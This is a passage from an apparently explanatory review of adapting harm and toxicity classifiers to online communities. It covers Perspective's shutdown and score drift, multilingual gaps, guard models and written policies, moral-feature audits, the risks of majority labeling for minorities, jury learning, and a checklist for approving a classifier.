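Jev's confidence scores could also help decide which cases go to a person. In the six subreddits, Jev was at least 80% confident in 45% of its answers, and 79.5% of those were right. That would be good enough to sort a moderator's queue, but one error in five is too many for automatic removal.

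A smaller trained model may also be able to follow unfamiliar rules. *Asking For It* (2025) trained models on moderation records from Reddit and Lemmy, a network of independently run forums, to choose which of a community's rules best fits a comment. The models reportedly work well on communities and rules absent from training.

#### Languages and the end of Perspective

A written policy doesn't help if the model misunderstands the text. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but only with general knowledge questions. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model scored 83.5% in German and 60.2% in Yoruba. This suggests it will also classify Yoruba less accurately, but measuring the difference would require a test with Yoruba comments and a policy. Older classifiers have the same weakness. Hartmann and colleagues cite a case where Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score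 of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

New projects can no longer use Perspective, because Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February. Jigsaw will shut the service down at the end of December and offers no help with migration. Detectors that use Perspective's score as a feature, like the one Ehsani and colleagues built for GitHub comments, will need a replacement and new weights, because a score of 0.7 from another classifier won't mean the same thing.

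None of the obvious replacements is ideal. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and covers only seven languages, and that OpenAI's moderation service can change without its name changing. Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma accept a definition of harm in the prompt, but whoever writes the prompt controls the definition, and few people keep careful records of prompt versions.

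Such records matter because Perspective changed without notice. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of test prompts, with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went from non-toxic to toxic. A threshold that a community had chosen for the earlier version would have been wrong for the later one.

### Moral features, harm categories and written policies

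Harm categories are the usual alternative to moral features. A guard model trained on them sorts texts into types such as fraud, violence and hate speech. The three approaches compare as follows:

| | Moral features | Harm categories | Written policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of informational harm | Poor: dangerous advice may express no moral concern | Good if the categories and training data include it | Potentially good, if the policy mentions it and the model knows the subject |
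| Transparency | High for word lists and simple weights, low for trained scorers | The category is clear, the reason for it often isn't | Anyone can read the rules, but the model's reasoning may be unreliable |
| Cost | Very low for word lists, high for prompted scorers | Moderate: labels for training, then a fairly small model | Low to set up, high for every text |
| Ease of adapting | Easy if only the weights differ | New categories need new labels and training | Easy: edit the policy or add past decisions |
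| Contesting a decision | A user can dispute a score or weight, but few will understand either | A user can argue that the text doesn't belong in the category | A user can argue about a specific rule |

All three have difficulty detecting informational harm when recognizing it takes specialist knowledge. *ExpGuard* gives the example of a request for ways to hide high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the request is for help misleading investors. A moral scorer would probably not flag it, and a general guard model might not either.

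ExpGuard was trained on about 20,000 examples from finance, medicine and law, plus more general data, and its labels cover 13 categories of harm. It beat WildGuard by up to 15.3% at classifying replies in these fields. ExpGuard has an advantage because its training and test sets were built by related methods, but the result still suggests that subject knowledge matters more here than the choice between moral and harm categories.

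A community can also get inspectable scores without moral features. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) trains a simple classifier on each subreddit's past removals, and the classifier gives every term a score. These classifiers reproduce moderators' decisions about as well as ChatGPT does. However, a list of scored terms reveals less than moral features do about the values behind the decisions.

A policy-following model can explain its decision in writing, and a user can dispute an explanation more easily than a weight. But OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented material, including rules that aren't in the policy, so a person should handle appeals by comparing the text with the actual rule. With a jury system, a user could also ask how much the jury's makeup would have to change to reverse the decision. If changing one seat would reverse it, the decision deserves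 another review. For example, if one group's predicted rating for a comment is 1.8 and another's is 0.7, a jury with three members of the first group and nine of the second averages 0.98 and lets the comment through, while a jury with four and eight averages 1.07 and flags it.

### Whether moral features are still worth keeping

Moral features are most useful for auditing a filter. A developer could score several thousand texts for each moral foundation, have local people judge which texts are harmful, and compare the filter's error rates across foundations. If the filter blocked 30% of harmless texts about degradation and 5% of harmless texts about cheating, it would be enforcing purity more strictly than the community does. A single overall false alarm rate would hide this, and categories such as "hate" and "harassment" might hide it too. The audit doesn't require the filter to use moral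 scores, so it also works on a closed commercial model.

Moral foundation scores can also accurately explain the decisions of a simple detector. With logistic regression, one can calculate exactly how much the degradation score added to a comment's log-odds, whereas a language model's explanation may have little to do with how it reached its answer. But the explanation will still mislead the user if the scorer doesn't measure what its label says, for example if "degradation" really measures unpleasant words in general.

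The argument against keeping moral foundations as features is that a good guard model can already apply a rule such as "don't compare people to vermin" directly, without converting the text into five foundation scores and inferring the rule from them. It can also apply rules about medical advice or fraud, which the foundations barely cover. The most adaptable moral scorers are themselves prompted language models, so using one as a first step may save nothing. Even an audit could use values that the community names itself, such as *qeirat* in Iran, instead of a list devised by American psychologists.

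This argument is persuasive for detection wherever a community can afford the model and the model follows its rules reliably. The *PluRule* results show that models don't yet follow many local rules reliably, although newer models may improve on GPT-5.2. Computing demands also still matter. In some recent product launches, OpenAI devoted up to 16% of its computing to safety reasoning. It often runs small classifiers first and sends only the texts they select to the larger model. Moral scores could serve in such a first stage, but they would have to prove useful compared with ordinary toxicity and topic classifiers. The case for moral features is better for auditing, because a fixed set of dimensions lets a developer compare different filters and track one filter over time.

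### When the majority is the problem

Adapting a classifier to a community usually means adapting it to the majority, which can make things worse for minorities within the community. Suppose 10% of a forum's members belong to a group that the others routinely insult, and only members of that group see the insults as harmful. If three random members label each comment and the majority wins, the insults will be labeled harmful only 2.8% of the time. A detector refitted on those labels would learn not to flag the insults, and would still score high accuracy against the labels.

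A classifier can harm minorities by flagging too much or too little. Hartmann and colleagues review evidence that Perspective flagged African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often while missing hate against marginalised groups. No single threshold fixes both problems, because a lower one removes more of a group's own speech and a higher one lets more abuse through. Relying on past moderation decisions carries a similar risk, and Mazzoni and Failla warn that it may reproduce old inconsistency or bias.

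A universal standard may not protect minorities either. Kachwala and colleagues argue that centralised platforms favour mainstream norms and therefore remove more content from marginalised groups. A forum run by such a group could adapt its filter to protect its own way of speaking. This is a good reason to allow local adaptation there, but it doesn't protect a minority in somebody else's forum.

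Jury learning is a more direct remedy because it can give the targets of abuse more seats than their numbers alone would give them. It also makes clear whose opinions count. But somebody still has to choose the jurors, and Gordon and colleagues accept that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier. They recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting people challenge it. They also warn against treating a group as if it had one opinion, and against platforms using a jury to avoid responsibility for their decisions.

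Personal thresholds let people hide what they find offensive without imposing their standard on others. They work reasonably well for crude language, but they don't protect a person from threats or from a campaign to drive them out, because everyone else can still read and act on those messages.

The most workable approach is probably to set a minimum standard that no community can vote to remove, covering things like threats and attacks on protected groups, and to allow local adaptation above it. The people who set the minimum will have biases, so members of affected groups need to help write it. Developers should also measure false positives and false negatives separately for each group. In the invented forum, this would reveal the problem that can't be seen in overall accuracy, provided that members of the targeted group supplied some of the test labels.

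### A checklist for approving a classifier

Someone asked to approve a harm classifier for a new community should get answers to these questions before it goes live:

- **What counts as harmful, and who decided?** The definition should say whether it covers rudeness, hate speech, dangerous advice or all three. Members of the groups most likely to be targeted should have helped to write it.
- **Did anyone test it on this community's text?** The test needs a random sample at the usual rate of harm, plus enough harmful examples to measure recall. With 100 harmful texts, a recall of 0.80 has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.
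- **How many false alarms will there be per 1,000 texts?** Moderators should see this number, because precision from a balanced test set will be too optimistic.
- **Which part failed, if it did badly?** Local readers should check the moral scores separately from the harm labels. Otherwise, developers may refit weights when the scorer is misreading slang.
- **Do the moral features add anything?** The developer should compare the detector with versions that use lexical cues and non-moral scores, and with a guard model that has the community's rules.
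- **Who is worse off?** Missed abuse and false alarms should both be reported for each language and each sizeable group, using labels from members of that group as well as the majority's.
- **Does it cover assistant replies?** If so, the test should include the user's question, safe refusals full of moral words, and harmful advice with none.
- **Can the same version be run again next year?** The records should include the model version, prompt, policy, weights and threshold. A service that can change without notice needs regular retesting on a fixed set of texts.
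- **What happens to a flagged text?** A detector with modest precision can sort a queue for people to review. Automatic removal needs much stronger evidence.
- **How does somebody appeal?** The user should learn which rule or category applied, and a person with the power to reverse the decision should review the text in context.
- **What would trigger a review or a shutdown?** The approval should name the person responsible, a date for the next test, and the error rates at which the community will stop using the classifier.
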